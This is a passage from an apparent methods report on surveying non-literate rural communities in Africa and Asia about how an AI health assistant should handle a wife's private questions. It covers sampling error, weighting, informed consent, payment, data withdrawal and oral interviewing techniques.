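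As with internet surveys, the coverage error is the share of people left out times the gap between their average answer and everyone else's. Suppose the procedure misses 30 per cent of adults. If 60 per cent of those it covers would let the assistant tell the husband, but only 40 per cent of those it misses would, the survey will find 60 per cent support when the true figure is 54, an error of 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. More interviews won't reduce this error. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 57 to 63 with 1,000 answers and from 59.7 to 60.3 with 100,000, and neither includes the true figure.

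In practice the team doesn't know how the people it missed would answer. If it knows nothing about the missing 30 per cent, true support could be anywhere from 42 per cent, if none of them agree, to 72 per cent, if all of them do. Even a few dozen interviews with displaced families or herders could help show which end of that range is more plausible.

### The cost of interviewing neighbours

Doing eight or twenty interviews in one place saves a lot of travel. But neighbours share a chief, a radio station and often a religion, so a second interview in the same village usually adds less information than a first interview in a new one. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intracluster correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everyone in a village gives the same answer. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the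 variance of an estimate, is then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of interviews per village. With 1,000 interviews in 50 villages, m is 20. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the 1,000 interviews are worth about 345 independent ones. The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 5.

Spreading the same interviews over 125 villages would give an effective sample of about 590, while putting them all in ten villages would give about 90. Adding interviews in the same 50 villages soon adds little, because the effective sample cannot exceed the number of villages divided by ρ, which here is 500.

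There is little evidence for estimating ρ for opinions about AI. In eight surveys that ICF International lists, ρ for contraceptive use averaged 0.047 and ranged from 0.023 to 0.084. Views on what a wife may keep from her husband could well be more uniform within a village than contraceptive use is, so 0.1 seems sensible for planning. Published margins of error can leave out the effect of this clustering. Afrobarometer gives a margin of 2.8 points for 1,200 interviews, which is correct for a simple random sample, but with eight interviews per area and a ρ of 0.1 the margin would be about 3.7 points.

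### How phone and online samples compare with home visits

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several organizations surveyed the same countries in different ways. Collins, Contreras and colleagues (2024), in *Can Remote Survey Methods Yield Nationally Representative Samples in LMICs?*, compared 31 of these samples, from nine low- and middle-income countries, with official household surveys. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), the research nonprofit where most of them work, mainly dialled random numbers. The World Bank mostly called people whose numbers came from an earlier home survey, Facebook invited its own users, and Afrobarometer visited homes.

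The table shows the average gap between each type of sample and the official figure, in percentage points, before and after weighting:

| Group | Random dialling | Numbers from a home survey | Facebook | Home visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −5, then +3 | 0, then 0 | −16, then −6 | −3, then −4 |
| Over 55 | −12, then −7 | 0, then −3 | −10, then −7 | −4, then −4 |
| Did not finish primary school | −20, then −7 | +2, then −1 | −25, then −25 | −10, then −10 |
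| Living in a major city | +9, then −3 | −5, then 0 | +29, then +31 | −2, then −2 |
| Employed before the pandemic | +8, then +7 | +2, then +1 | no data | −2, then −3 |

A large sample did not prevent bias. In Kenya, Facebook collected 238,564 responses and Afrobarometer 2,400, but women made up only 28 per cent of Facebook's respondents, compared with 50 per cent of Afrobarometer's and an official figure of 52 per cent.

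The row on primary school matters most here because it comes closest to counting non-literate people. People in that row were 27 per cent of adults in the official surveys, and sampling through Facebook missed nearly all of them. Calling numbers collected in a home survey did well, but that result appears to rest on one survey in Kenya. Afrobarometer's shortfall of 10 points is more surprising. Some of it may be real change, because most of the official surveys were two to five years older and schooling had probably spread in the meantime. Afrobarometer also replaces absent households and limits the languages it uses, which may account for some of the rest, but Collins and colleagues tested neither explanation.

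They attribute much of the difference between the two kinds of phone survey to who responds, since both used live interviewers and the same mobile networks. *Representativeness in RDD surveys in 9 LMICs* (Warren, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that response rates in IPA's random-dialling surveys ranged from 6 per cent in Mexico City to 59 per cent in Burkina Faso, while response rates in home surveys such as DHS rarely fall below 90 per cent.

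### What weighting can and can't repair

A respondent's weight is the number of people they represent. In an area sample, the basic weight is one divided by the person's chance of selection. If one person is picked from each sampled household, a woman who lives with three others therefore counts four times as much as a woman who lives alone. Analysts can rely on these weights because they know each respondent's chance of selection.

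Post-stratification is riskier. The analyst compares the finished sample with census totals and gives extra weight to underrepresented groups. A phone sample of 1,000 with the average shortfall from random dialling would include about 70 people who had not finished primary school, instead of 270. Each of the 70 would get a weight of 27/7, or about 3.9, and everyone else a weight of 73/93, or about 0.8.

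Uneven weights also inflate the variance. A standard approximation is

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

which gives about 620 for this sample, before any loss from clustering. And there are still only 70 people in the group, so any statement about their opinions has a margin of error of about 12 points.

That margin is valid only if the 70 who answered resemble the 200 who are missing, and they may not. People who answer a call from a stranger have a phone, a signal and a charged battery, and nobody has stopped them from picking up. Suppose 30 per cent of the unschooled people who answer would let the assistant tell the husband, compared with 60 per cent of those who can't be reached or don't answer. If those who answer make up a quarter of all unschooled adults, the true figure for the group is 52.5 per cent. Weighting would put it at 30 per cent, and the national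 estimate would be about 6 points too low.

Collins and colleagues' results show how easy it is to overrate weighting. It cut the schooling gap in random dialling from 20 points to 7, but the weights for most of those samples included schooling, so some improvement was guaranteed. The Facebook weights relied mainly on age, sex and region and did not narrow the schooling gap. Employment is a fairer test because the random-dialling weights did not include it, and weighting only cut the employment gap from 8 points to 7. Weighting also failed in a Nigerian comparison of phone survey methods.

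In *Representativeness of individual-level data in COVID-19 phone surveys*, Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg (2021) tried a more elaborate correction on World Bank surveys in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. Because the phone numbers came from earlier home surveys, they knew the age, sex, schooling and work of every adult in the household, including those who were not interviewed by phone. Household heads gave 74 to 83 per cent of the interviews but made up 33 to 39 per cent of adults. In Nigeria, 27 per cent of respondents were women.

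In Malawi, callers dialled each household's numbers in random order, yet there too, most respondents (79 per cent) were household heads. Heads were more likely to own a phone, and in about a third of interviews the person who answered passed the phone to someone else, often the head. A wife may therefore answer her own phone and still have her husband speak for the household.

Brubaker and colleagues estimated each adult's chance of becoming the respondent, sorted adults into ten groups by that chance, and gave more weight to respondents from the groups least likely to be interviewed. In Nigeria, this cut the excess of household heads from 50 points to 12 and the shortage of women from 24 to 7. But phone owners in Malawi were still over-represented by 26 points, down from 52, and in Uganda a 4-point shortage of women became a 4-point excess. The weighting also widened the margins of error.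 The researchers conclude that surveys must choose an adult at random within each household to produce reliable data on individuals.

*Six Years of High-Frequency Phone Surveys* (Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 200,000 interviews in six African countries. It finds that better survey design can reduce these biases, but makes interviews longer and the logistics more complicated.

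All these checks concern facts such as sex, schooling and work, which can be compared with a good home survey. No official survey records how many people would let an AI assistant tell a husband what his wife has asked it. A team that weights its answers to a question like this usually can't find out whether the weights helped, so it should publish the unweighted make-up of its sample with the results, as Collins and colleagues recommend.

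### When a small hand-picked sample is enough

Purposive sampling means choosing people for what they are likely to know, or because they differ from one another. ICF International bars it from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) because nobody can calculate how precise the results are. For the same reason, it is unsuitable for estimating what share of people hold a view. If eight of 20 hand-picked wives say the assistant should lie to husbands, the 40 per cent may reflect how the team picked the wives more than what people in the district think.

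Researchers need only one person to voice a value that nobody on the team had listed, but random sampling is a slow way to find that person. A view held by one adult in a hundred has about a 45 per cent chance of turning up in 60 independent random interviews. A team that seeks out midwives, second wives, widows and herders might hear it on the first day. Many researchers stop when further interviews bring up nothing new, but this works only if they keep changing the kind of person they approach, because interviews with twenty farmers from the same church may quickly stop producing new ideas.

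Hand-picking is also often the only practical way to hear from people the household procedure misses. A team can visit a camp for displaced families, a well where herders water their animals, or a place where maids spend their day off. The team should report these people's answers separately, because it has no basis for adding them to the district's percentages.

Sometimes a team needs a reliable figure for a small group. If the group is 2 per cent of the population, a national sample of 1,200 will include about 24 of its members, giving a margin of error of 20 points. Interviewing 200 members reduces the margin to about 7 points, before allowing for clustering. Afrobarometer has oversampled the Tuareg-populated regions of Mali and the islands of Zanzibar. Because it selects extra areas rather than extra members of an ethnic group, it knows each resident's chance of selection and can weight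 the additional interviews down when calculating national figures. The team decides separately how much influence such a group should have on a model's training.

For most alignment projects, it makes sense to first interview a few dozen hand-picked people to find out what they care about, then survey a random sample to estimate how many others agree. A team that starts with the random sample can only measure support for values it has already thought of.

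An alignment project may not have to draw its own random sample if an existing survey will carry its questions. Afrobarometer has started its eleventh round of face-to-face interviews and aims to cover 40 countries, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Afrobarometer begins Round 11 surveys, aims to cover 40 African countries*. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program is a less certain partner because the United States ended its funding in February 2025. It now relies partly on a three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation, which helps to complete only some of its surveys.

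## Consent, payment and control of the data

The team may randomly select a woman who cannot read, has never been online, and lives in a village where strangers are expected to visit the chief first. Before interviewing her about the health assistant, the team needs the chief's permission to work in the village and her own consent to take part. Most of the evidence on how to obtain meaningful consent comes from medical research, so applying it to AI involves some inference.

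### From the chief's permission to a recorded yes

Hirmer, Leonard and colleagues (2021), in *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities*, advise teams to learn who makes decisions in a village and to approach its leaders in the customary way, so that people know why the strangers are there and are less suspicious. But a leader's permission can never replace the individual's consent under the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, CIOMS, 2016). A woman who knows that the chief approved the study may feel unable to refuse. The interviewer should tell her in private that she can refuse, and if she does, might stay a few minutes so that neighbours don't find out.

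In some places a senior relative must sit in on an interview, or a man must accompany a woman. Hirmer and colleagues favor accommodating such customs where possible. If the husband must be present, though, it is safer to drop the questions about what wives may keep from husbands.

The explanation should be spoken, in familiar words, because long forms tend to confuse people. Hirmer and colleagues give the example of telling someone in a village without electricity that her data will be stored on a password-protected computer. She could more easily judge a statement such as "four people will listen to this recording, and none of them lives here."

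*SUCCEED Africa*, the protocol for a study of support for people with psychosis in four African countries, describes how people who are not comfortable reading and writing can give consent. The researcher plays a standard recording in a local language and answers questions, with an impartial witness listening to the recording. The participant signs with a thumbprint or an X. The witness signs to confirm that the participant heard the information, and the researcher signs to confirm that the participant understood it.

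The US Code of Federal Regulations (*45 CFR § 46.117*, 2020) allows an ethics board to waive the signature on a consent form where signing forms is not the norm, if the risk is minimal and the team documents consent in another way. The board can also waive it where the form would be the only record linking a person to the study and the main danger is a breach of confidentiality. The second waiver could suit a wife who doesn't want her husband to find a form in the house. Neighbours might recognize her voice in a recording of her spoken consent, so the team should store it separately from her answers.

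### How much participants understand

A thumbprint on a consent form does not show that the person understood what they agreed to. *Guardians and research staff experiences and views about the consent process*, a study of hospital research in Malawi, cites a Ugandan finding that a third of participants did not know they could withdraw, although every consent form mentioned it. Staff in Malawi admitted that pressure to meet study targets limited how much they explained.

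A malaria treatment trial in the Gambia provides a better measurement. In *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (2015), Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues randomly assigned 311 adults, more than three-quarters of them without formal education, to one of two explanations. One group heard field staff interpret an English information sheet aloud, the usual practice. The other watched a 19-minute local-language video in which members of the trial team acted out what would happen. Interviewers then asked everyone 26 questions.

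The median score was 64 per cent with the video and 40 per cent with the usual explanation. (The paper's separate figures for men and women imply a median nearer 67 for the video group.) Afolabi and colleagues estimated that scores would halve after about 67 days with the video and 41 without it. Women understood less than men.

The video also changed what people thought they had agreed to. In later group discussions, most people who had heard the usual explanation felt it was morally wrong to leave before the study ended, while most of those who had seen the video thought they could leave at any time. Participants generally took a signature or thumbprint as a commitment. One said that anyone who gives it has "promised to be part of the study".

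The gain from the Gambian video may not have come from its pictures. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* found that audiovisual aids did no better than text, though its participants used electronic forms and their comprehension was already 86 per cent. The Gambian video also replaced improvised interpretation with a fixed script, which may have helped by itself. A good audio recording might therefore achieve much of the gain, but the Gambian trial did not test one.

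People can also mistake research for a service. *Participant understanding of informed consent in a multidisease community-based health screening* describes a study in rural South Africa whose participants found it hard to separate the research from health care, although one woman who signed with a cross knew that nothing was compulsory. A team that asks people about an AI health assistant should expect the same confusion.

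The interviewer can check understanding by asking the person a few open questions: who will hear their words, what happens if they stop halfway, and when it is too late to take their answers back. If the person gets one wrong, the interviewer explains it again, and if they still get it wrong, she should not go ahead. The team also shouldn't pay interviewers for each completed interview, because that would reward them for accepting doubtful consent.

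### Reuse, and withdrawal from a trained model

A woman who tells an interviewer how an AI assistant should treat wives may never use the assistant, and her answer may affect strangers. In a malaria trial, by contrast, the patient takes the drug and can report side effects.

Developers may also find uses for her words that nobody had in mind when she spoke. Video Volunteers, an organization that trains people in poor Indian districts to film local problems, used AI to analyse 472 of its videos. Only 85 were labelled "health", but the rest also contained plenty about health, such as accounts of daily wage earners who avoided treatment so as not to lose income. That use seems benign, but a less well-meaning analyst could use the same method to pick out villages that distrust vaccines.

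The CIOMS guidelines allow broad consent to unspecified future research on stored medical samples and related data, if the institution holding them has proper rules for their use. They also require new consent when a study changes substantially. For offline participants that means another visit, so it is worth asking at the start for separate consent for this system and for any others.

Withdrawal is harder to promise. Before training, the team can erase a woman's recording, transcript and choices, provided it has kept a code that links them to her. After training, erasing them does not remove their influence on the model, a distinction that Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) draw in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. If D is all the training data, F is the part to remove and A is the training procedure, which involves some chance, then removal is exact only when

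distribution of the altered model = distribution of A(D without F)

In other words, nobody could distinguish the altered model from one that had never learned from her answers. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) reports that retraining from scratch achieves this but costs too much for modern language models.

With preference data, the developer would have to retrain the reward model as well. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes a method that takes less computation than retraining both models. Normal training adjusts the reward model to fit people's choices better. The proposed method adjusts it in the opposite direction for the unwanted choices, then fine-tunes the language model further. This reduces the influence of those choices but doesn't guarantee that none is left.

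One person's effect on a score is usually tiny. If 60 of 100 people prefer response A to response B, the gap between the responses' Bradley-Terry scores is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If one of the 60 withdraws, the gap falls to 0.39. If 20 of them withdraw together, perhaps because their village has a dispute with the developer, it falls to zero. A distinctive story poses a bigger problem because a language model trained on transcripts may memorize and repeat it. The team can reduce that risk by training only on people's choices, not their stories.

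Hirmer and colleagues recommend setting a deadline for withdrawal and giving people a local phone number and the name of a responsible person nearby. People without a phone need that nearby contact. The withdrawal deadline should fall before training starts.

### A truthful explanation in about 80 words

An honest explanation has to cover who wants the answers, what they will do with them, what the respondent will and won't receive, how she can stop, and when withdrawal ceases to work. If a machine will ask the questions, the interviewer must say that too, which one study of AI interviewers failed to do. For the health assistant, the words might be:

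> We work for a company whose machine talks with people about health. We are asking people how it should behave. We will record your answers, and the company will use them to teach this machine and perhaps others. We bring no medicine or other help. You can stop at any time and we will still pay you. Until harvest, you can ask Amina at the mill to have your answers erased. After that, the machine may have learned from them, and we cannot promise to undo that.

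The interviewer would then state the payment amount and who will hear the recording, and ask the person what she understood. Some people will refuse when they hear the last sentence, which adds to non-response error, but leaving it out would mislead people into taking part.

### Fair pay and answers meant to please

Answering questions takes people away from their fields or market stalls. The CIOMS guidelines call for payment that reflects this time, with the local minimum wage as a reference, and for a proportionate share for people who leave early. The payment must not be so large that people take part against their better judgement, but according to the guidelines there is little danger of this when the research carries low risk.

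Hirmer and colleagues are more concerned with how payment affects the data. It can skew who takes part and make respondents feel that they owe the interviewer a pleasing answer, though the review does not measure either effect. They pass on three suggestions, which are to avoid advertising the payment, to leave out the amount, or to give goods that are hard to find locally. Leaving out the amount is hard to reconcile with informed consent, so it is better to keep payment out of the recruitment and state the sum before asking for consent. Goods can also backfire. Politicians in rural Uganda buy votes with soap, so a researcher who hands out soap may seem to be doing the same.

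Karya, an Indian nonprofit that pays low-income people to produce data for AI and evaluate models, is the best-known example of paying far more than the minimum wage. TIME reported that in 2023 it paid about $5 an hour for reading text aloud, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and NDTV (2026) gives the same hourly rate. One teacher earned 2,570 rupees for about six hours' work, about as much as she kept from a month of teaching after bus fares. A team that paid villagers only the minimum wage, about 25 cents an hour by these figures, would offer them a tiny fraction of the £9 an hour that PRISM paid people online for similar judgements.

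Despite the high hourly rate, most workers have earned little. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports $3.2 million in total wages and 134,565 workers, or about $24 each. The workers it profiles had earned between $333 and $3,000, so they are far from typical. By July 2026, according to Karya, the totals had reached $4.42 million and more than 200,000 workers, or at most about $22 each. Many of those who signed up may have done very little work.

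Karya also promises royalties when it resells a dataset, and TIME reported that contributors would share all the resale revenue in proportion to the hours they worked. In the Policy Circle article *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, Gopikrishnan Annamalai and Kavya Sanjaya of Christ University in Bengaluru call the royalty payments thin. They add that commercial firms prefer to buy data outright, and that a worker's contribution becomes harder to track once it is part of a trained model.

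Karya paid a 50 per cent bonus for recordings of sentences read aloud if a reviewer found the reading correct. A reviewer can't check an opinion this way, and a bonus for "correct" values would teach people to guess what the reviewer wants. A team should therefore pay respondents a flat sum for their time, whatever they say or skip. To see if money changes the answers, it could pay a randomly chosen half of the respondents somewhat more and compare the two groups. It should also ask each woman how she wants to be paid, since mobile money may go to her husband's phone.

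Karya's experience also provides little evidence about recruiting non-literate people, because its average worker is a woman in her early twenties with 11 or 12 years of schooling, and the work requires a smartphone.

### Control by the community

Individual consent lets a person withhold their own answers, but it gives their village no say over how a developer uses the villagers' combined answers. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this collective interest. Under these principles, data about an Indigenous people should benefit that people, and they should decide who may use it. Whoever holds the data must be able to show how it supports them, and should put their rights and wellbeing first at every stage.

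Advocates of Māori data sovereignty in New Zealand similarly argue that Māori should govern data that comes from Māori or concerns their people, language and lands. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has built speech recognition from recordings that its community contributed. It shares data under a licence that is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and requires that Māori benefit from the data's use.

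Hirmer and colleagues also want communities to own their data, and acknowledge that this seldom happens. Unlike many Māori tribes, a randomly chosen village may have no institution with the standing to govern data. If the chief governs it, he could block the release of wives' answers about secrecy, or demand to see them. A council that includes women and young people might work better if it had to approve each new use of the data but never saw individual answers. Data-Pop Alliance's *The CODE for Building Participatory and Ethical Data Projects* describes councils of independent volunteers who oversee data projects, but these councils only advise. For a council's veto to be binding, the developer would have to accept it in a contract before receiving the data.

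Researchers rarely bring results back in a useful form, and people who answer survey after survey without seeing any change eventually refuse to take part. For communities that don't read, Hirmer and colleagues suggest sharing results through murals, artwork, speeches or songs. If the team holds a meeting before training the model, people can say whether it misunderstood them. Radio can reach women who can't attend, but they can't easily reply. A mural lasts for years but has room for only one or two findings.

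Whichever it uses, the team should report what the developer did with the answers and what it declined to do, without exposing anyone. If the team holds eight interviews in a village and then announces that one wife there hides her injections from her husband, it could put her in danger, so it should report results like this for the whole district.

### Whether the collection is extractive

A project may follow fair procedures and still be part of an unfair exchange. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, argue that AI companies rely on cheap labour in poorer countries while most of the value goes to firms in richer ones. They think even well-meant efforts to include "diverse values" can turn people's social lives into data for others to extract. They also object to treating "Global South users" as a single group, since a well-paid programmer and a content moderator in the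 same country may have very different experiences of AI.

Consent and good pay do not fully answer this charge. A woman can understand the whole explanation and earn a fair wage, yet have no influence over the product she is improving. But leaving her out also harms her, since the assistant may reach her district anyway. Hirmer and colleagues point out that communities left out of language data also lose the benefits of the technology.

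Zhang and Lu want to include the people most exposed to harm from AI by letting them help shape what it does and contest the results, which is more than a survey normally offers. A team can get partway there by finding out, before it enters a village, which system will use the answers and who at the developer has agreed to act on them. If it can name neither, it has good reason not to go.

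## Face-to-face oral interviews

Once the woman agrees to take part, the interviewer sits down with her and asks whether the health assistant should answer the husband. Her reply will depend on what she thinks, but also on how the question sounds in her language, who asks it and who else can hear. Survey researchers have measured these influences in several African countries, mostly with questions about politics, sex, farming and personality. They did not ask about AI, so an alignment team can use their results to learn which errors to look for, but not to estimate how large those errors will be.

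### Writing questions for listeners

An online form might ask, "To what extent do you agree that the assistant should not disclose one spouse's queries to the other unless safety is at risk?" A listener would have to hold a negative, an exception and a scale in her head, with no chance to reread. A story told in order is easier to follow: "Halima asks the machine about the injection. That evening her husband Yusuf asks what she wanted to know. Should the machine tell him, or keep it to itself?" The interviewer can ask about the exception for danger separately. The order of the two options should vary at random between interviews, since some people will repeat the last one they heard.

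One translator then puts the script into the local language, and a second, who has not seen the original, translates it back. Laajaj and Macours (2019), in *Measuring Skills in Developing Countries*, did this for a survey of farmers in western Kenya, nearly all of whom answered in Luo. Comparing the back-translation with the original revealed problems in a substantial number of questions, especially those about personality and attitudes, because abstract ideas often have no everyday word. Questions about privacy, fairness or respect will probably have the same problem. Back-translation also misses some faults, since a word-for-word translation may match the original when translated back and still make little sense to a farmer.

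To find those faults, the team reads each question to people like the future respondents, asks them to restate it in their own words, and then asks why they answered as they did. If three people in ten think the question is whether wives should use injections at all, the team needs to rewrite it.

Laajaj and Macours asked follow-up questions of this kind, then tried a long version of the survey on 120 farmers and dropped questions that nearly everyone answered the same way. This suited their aim of telling farmers apart. In a survey of values, near-unanimity may be the most useful finding, so the team should keep such questions and check that people also reject the opposite statement.

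### Choosing interviewers and running the interview

Uganda has 41 languages, and only about 5 per cent of Ugandans speak English fluently, so a national survey there needs many interviewers. Hirmer and colleagues recommend hiring people who know the local dialect and having them practise on one another before fieldwork begins. In Kenya, Laajaj and Macours trained their interviewers for two weeks, partly in the field. For questions about values, interviewers should spend much of their practice on follow-ups, so that they ask "Can you tell me more?" rather than "So you think it should be private?", which suggests an answer.

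An interviewer's expensive car, tablet or loud voice can make people guarded or eager to please, according to Hirmer and colleagues. They also cite a finding that people give longer answers to interviewers who take longer over their questions.

Privacy is hard to arrange. Among the Baganda and Basoga of Uganda, custom allows the male head of a household, if he is present, to speak for his wife and children. Hirmer and colleagues advise interviewing some people individually and others in women's, men's and mixed groups, because people say different things in each setting. To interview a couple, two interviewers could arrive together and talk to the husband and wife at the same time, out of earshot of each other. Each interviewer should have harmless questions, perhaps about crops, to switch to if someone walks up. They should also note who could hear each sensitive question, so that an analyst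 can later separate the answers given within earshot of others.

The interviewer should record the conversation and also take notes, since batteries run out and rain on an iron roof can drown out a voice. She should then transcribe the recording herself. Hirmer and colleagues give the example of *omunyoro*, which means "husband" to the Toro people of Uganda and "member of the tribe" to their neighbours in Bunyoro. A transcriber from Bunyoro could mistake a wish to keep secrets from husbands for a wish to keep them from an ethnic group. Even where speech recognition can produce the transcript, the interviewer should check it and add any laughs or long pauses it leaves out.

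### Answering without reading

Picture cards are one of several ways interviewers can get more than a yes or no from someone who can't read a scale. The respondent points to her choice or lays the cards out in order of importance. The pictures should be in one style and show familiar things, because a brighter or stranger card draws attention regardless of what it represents.

Beans work well for questions about quantities. The interviewer puts ten on a mat and says, "Think of ten husbands in this village. How many would be angry to learn that their wife had asked about injections?" The respondent moves that many to one side. The interviewer can first check that the respondent understands the method by asking them to show with beans how likely it is to rain tomorrow, and how likely it is to rain at some time this week. Someone who puts down fewer beans for the week has probably not understood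 the task.

A ladder or staircase turns a numerical scale into a picture, with the lowest step for the worst machine the respondent can imagine and the top step for the best. *Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* describes a survey in rural Sierra Leone for which researchers tested two pictorial scales and chose the staircase because it gave better answers in their trial. Most participants still struggled in the main survey. Some stopped using the stairs after a few questions and just said yes or no. Others pointed only to the top and bottom steps, or pointed to one step while giving a spoken explanation that contradicted it. Negative statements confused participants the most.

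A two-step question works without the picture. The interviewer asks whether the machine should tell Yusuf, and then asks, "Are you very sure or a little sure?" The two answers give a four-point scale, but the respondent never has to weigh more than two options at once. If she can answer only the first question, that answer is still usable. The Sierra Leone results suggest that this is the safest default, although the researchers there did not try it. A choice between two concrete actions is easier still, but the team learns less about how strongly people feel.

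### Asking why everyday objects matter

Hirmer and colleagues work on interviews that use pictures to elicit values without naming them. These "User-Perceived Values" are the benefits, concerns and feelings that people see as motivating them. The interviewer lays out 45 cards showing everyday items and asks the respondent to pick five, rank them and explain each choice. She keeps asking why, so an answer about a television might lead to the news, and then to the respondent's fear of disease.

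van Boven, Hirmer and Conforti (2022), in *At the Intersection of NLP and Sustainable Development*, used the method in 214 interviews in rural India and Uganda, as part of a project on electrical appliances. Twelve local interviewers spent one to two hours with each person, who received the equivalent of a day's wages. The team translated the interviews into English, partly because a dialect could reveal where someone lived, and divided them into 5,333 sentences. Eight annotators then labelled the sentences with a list of 58 values. One respondent had chosen the television because news about Covid "helps us to stay alert", and the annotators labelled that sentence with safety, preventative health and access to information.

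The resulting dataset is probably the closest thing to a ready-made record of values from communities where many people cannot read. Its most common label, income, occurs 562 times, while morality occurs once. People probably seldom bring up morality when a stranger asks why they want an item such as a fridge, so a developer who took these counts at face value could underestimate how much villagers think about right and wrong.

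The labelling rule may also have removed some of the subtler values. Between three and five annotators read each sentence, and van Boven and colleagues kept a label only if at least three chose it. If each annotator independently had a 70 per cent chance of noticing a value, it would be kept 84 per cent of the time with five annotators but only 34 per cent with three, who must all agree. The researchers also trained a language model to assign the labels, and it did worse on values with few examples, so automated labelling would make rare values appear even less often.

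An alignment team could use the same procedure with different cards. The cards might show a midwife whispering to a wife, a husband holding the family's phone, and a chief at a meeting. The team would then ask respondents which of these people a talking machine should most resemble, and why. Nobody seems to have tried this. Cards of people could influence answers more than cards of objects, since respondents may recognize someone they dislike.

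### Where errors enter an interview

Hirmer and colleagues sort the errors in these interviews by whether they come from how interviewees are chosen, from the interviewer or from the interviewee. The table applies their list to the health assistant.

| Source | Bias | How it might arise | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Community | The team visits only villages near a paved road | Pick representative villages, and don't apply the results elsewhere |
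| Sampling | Participant | Mostly men come forward | Pick a varied group, and avoid tempting rewards |
| Observer | Confirmation | An interviewer who expects wives to want secrecy hears it in vague answers | Hire people with no stake in the subject |
| Observer | Misunderstanding | A transcriber takes a dialect word in the wrong sense | Hire locally, and let few people handle each interview |
| Observer | Interviewer | A devout interviewer phrases questions in religious terms | Train interviewers to keep their own views out |
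| Response | Recall | A woman leaves out a painful episode | Compare her account with other local information |
| Response | Social desirability | A wife says that husbands should know everything | Choose interviewers and settings with local norms in mind |
| Response | Recency | After a malaria outbreak, people talk mainly about malaria | Find out what has happened lately |
| Response | Acquiescence | People praise the assistant in the hope of getting a clinic | Ask about life in general, not only the project's subject |
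| Response | Priming | A poster about secrets hangs behind the interviewer | Use neutral wording and pictures |

They use "acquiescence" more broadly than usual, to cover any answer meant to please the visitors and bring benefits. Elsewhere in survey research, it means agreeing with a statement regardless of its content, which people also do out of politeness, fatigue or confusion.

The list draws on published research and years of fieldwork, but it does not show how well the countermeasures work, and some of them conflict. A local interviewer will understand the dialect but may also know the respondent's family, which could make the respondent less candid. Someone who speaks the same dialect but lives a few villages away may be the best compromise.

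### How much the interviewer changes the answer

Researchers measure an interviewer's influence by assigning interviewers to respondents at random and comparing the answers each interviewer gets. Di Maio and Fiala did this in a large survey in Uganda (*Be Wary of Those Who Ask*, 2020). The interviewer's identity had little effect on the answers to many questions, but it accounted for over 30 per cent of the variation in answers about political preferences.

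*The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* (Harling, Chanda and colleagues, 2019) analysed a trial in Zambia that had randomly assigned 16 interviewers to groups among 965 women. The interviewer accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in age, but 37 per cent of the variation in scores on a depression questionnaire and more than 15 per cent of the variation on most topics. Among women who reported sexual abuse in the past year, an estimated 84 per cent of those interviewed by women said a client had been responsible, compared with 42 per cent of those interviewed by men.

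Variation between interviewers makes a sample less informative, just as interviewing neighbours does. The same design-effect formula applies, with m now the number of interviews per interviewer and ρ the share of variation that the interviewer accounts for. If each interviewer does about 60 interviews and ρ is 0.15, the design effect is roughly 9.9, and the 965 interviews are about as informative as 100 independent ones for estimating an average. If 48 interviewers did about 20 each, the interviews would be as informative as about 250 independent ones. An alignment survey that relies on two or three excellent interviewers may be much less precise than it looks, and a reward model trained on its answers could learn the interviewers' habits as well as the villagers' values. A larger team does not help, however, if all its members push answers in the same direction, as a team of young graduates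 from the capital might.

**Ethnicity.** *Who's Asking?* (Adida, Ferree and colleagues, 2016) compared the ethnicity of more than 1,100 Afrobarometer interviewers in 14 African countries with that of the roughly 33,000 people they interviewed. In Uganda, 23 per cent of respondents told an interviewer from their own group that they felt more attached to that group than to the nation, compared with 17 per cent who told an interviewer from another group. In Kenya, 26 per cent told an interviewer from their own group that they trusted other groups, compared with 35 per cent who told an interviewer from another group.

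The differences were modest on average across the 14 countries, but up to ten times as large between Black and white South Africans. Among white respondents, 45 per cent of those with a Black interviewer said that life was better than under apartheid, compared with only 17 per cent of those with a white interviewer.

Afrobarometer matches interviewers to respondents by language rather than at random, and 82 per cent of Xhosa respondents had a Xhosa interviewer. Respondents whose interviewer came from outside their group might therefore have differed from the rest in other ways. Adida and colleagues adjusted for region, ethnic group and schooling, and most of their results held when they compared only people who had met the same interviewer. They suspect that people are less candid with outsiders, but their method cannot show this. People may also exaggerate their loyalty to their own group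 when one of its members interviews them.

**Sex and age.** Hirmer and colleagues report that in the study closest to the couple's case, William Axinn's 1991 work in Nepal, participants gave male interviewers less detail on matters such as sex and contraception. Women are an obvious choice for interviewing wives about injections, but matching by sex may not be enough. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership* describes a study in several African countries where women expressed more support for female leaders to female interviewers than to male ones. This difference disappeared when the interviewer and respondent were at least 15 years apart in age. Results also vary by place. In an Ethiopian study, male and female interviewers got much the same answers about women's empowerment.

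**Familiarity.** Baseler, Chen and Ginn (*Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, 2026) randomly assigned small-business owners in Kampala to a new interviewer or to one who had surveyed them before, and reached 836 of them. Answers to factual questions barely differed between the two groups. On politically or culturally sensitive questions, people were less likely to give socially accepted answers to a familiar interviewer, by 0.15 standard deviations on average. The difference was largest among refugees. Of those who met a new interviewer, 64 per cent said they felt connected to Uganda, and the share was 27 percentage points lower among those who met a familiar one.

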